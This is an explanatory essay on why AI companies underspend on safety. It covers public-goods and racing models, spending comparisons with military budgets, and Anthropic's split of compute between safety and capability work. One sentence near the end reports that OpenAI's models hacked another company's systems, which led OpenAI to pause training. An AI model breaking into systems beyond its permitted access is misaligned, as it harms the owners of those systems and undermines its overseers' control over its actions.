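Suppose four equal countries face a shared danger, and spending a total of S on protection saves the world 20 × √S. Together they would do best to spend 100, which would save 200. But each country receives only a quarter of the savings. Once total spending reaches 6.25, one more unit would save the country that paid for it less than one unit, so they stop there. If the same countries also compete over a prize of 100 at m = 1, they spend a total of 75 on arms and still get a quarter of the prize each. That 75 would cover most of the 100 needed for the best level of protection.

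AI companies face a similar problem, because a company that skimps on safety keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this cause of racing from two others, the prize for finishing first and the companies' impatience. It also cites research in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

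*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies may not slow down even when the danger is great, because a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a company could gain 50 by launching a similar one first. If the danger is the same whoever launches, the company gives up 50 by waiting and is no safer. This is true whether it would lose 1,000 or a million in a disaster.

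The size of the danger matters more if restraint can reduce it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If both are only slightly ahead of what is safe, they can pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far ahead, they race. A greater danger and faster safety progress both make a pause more likely. But the companies may race even if safety improves almost as fast as they can develop AI.

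A government can change these incentives within its own borders. Jones asks whether it should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The tax would make every company in the country contribute, but governments would still have to agree on who pays for protection that helps the whole world.

### What societies actually spend

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute that tracks military budgets, puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 a person. The figures for AI are less complete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports private AI investment in the United States and federal spending on AI contracts and grants. For safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of direct spending on reducing existential risks of all kinds.

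| Spending | Amount | Approximate share of output |
|---|---|---|
| World military, 2025 | $2,887 billion | 2.5% of world output |
| US military, 2025 | $954 billion | 3.1% of US output |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion | 0.9% of US output |
| US public AI contracts and grants, 2013–24 | $20 billion in total | Under 0.01% of US output a year |
| Reducing existential risks, about 2020 | $0.1 billion a year | 0.0001% of world output |

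Much more AI investment is coming. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) says that $7 trillion is at stake in the AI race, and reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

The share of output a country spends on its military seems to depend more on its neighbours than on its wealth. Switzerland is much richer per head than Poland, but it spends 0.8%, while Poland spends 4.5%, up from 1.9% in 2016. Ukraine spent 40% in 2025. The worldwide share has risen from 2.2% to 2.5% since 2016. These figures are consistent with countries mainly responding to threats from each other, and there is little sign that people buy more security just because they have become richer.

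The figure for existential risk is the least reliable in the table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it greatly understates what societies sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. It is also several years old, covers more than AI, and excludes most ordinary software security, which can protect people from attacks that use AI.

More recently, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began reporting how it divides its computing power. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. The 6% figure is somewhat lower than in Gan's starting allocation, where safety gets about 9% of research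 computing once customers' use is left out.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research relies more on people than on computers. The figures cover only one week at one company, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

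Total spending on safety is low even on a generous guess. If 6% of all private US investment in AI in 2025 had gone to safety, that would have been $17 billion, or about 0.06% of US output. Spending 1% of output, the level justified in most scenarios according to Jones's abstract, would require about $300 billion a year, more than all private US investment in AI. Safety research could hardly use that much at once, because too few people are trained to do it. Most of the money would have to go to other protection, such as defences against pandemics, or be income lost by delaying dangerous systems.

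Such delays already happen, although they don't appear in any budget. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked another company's systems. OpenAI could have used that time to develop better products.

Disagreement about the danger explains part of the gap between these budgets and the models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slower pace of development, and President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". A government that thinks the risk is tiny would spend almost nothing even in Jones's model. The heads of OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia accepted that the pace should be controlled but wanted companies to do it themselves, which leaves each company tempted to go faster than the others. Anthropic expects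 its division of computing power to change if companies coordinate on slowing down.

People are also more willing to pay for protection from a danger they can see. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, and reached 40% only after a full-scale invasion. A country that survives the first attack can still raise its spending. But safety research takes years, so a society that started funding it only after an AI catastrophe might have no chance to use the results.
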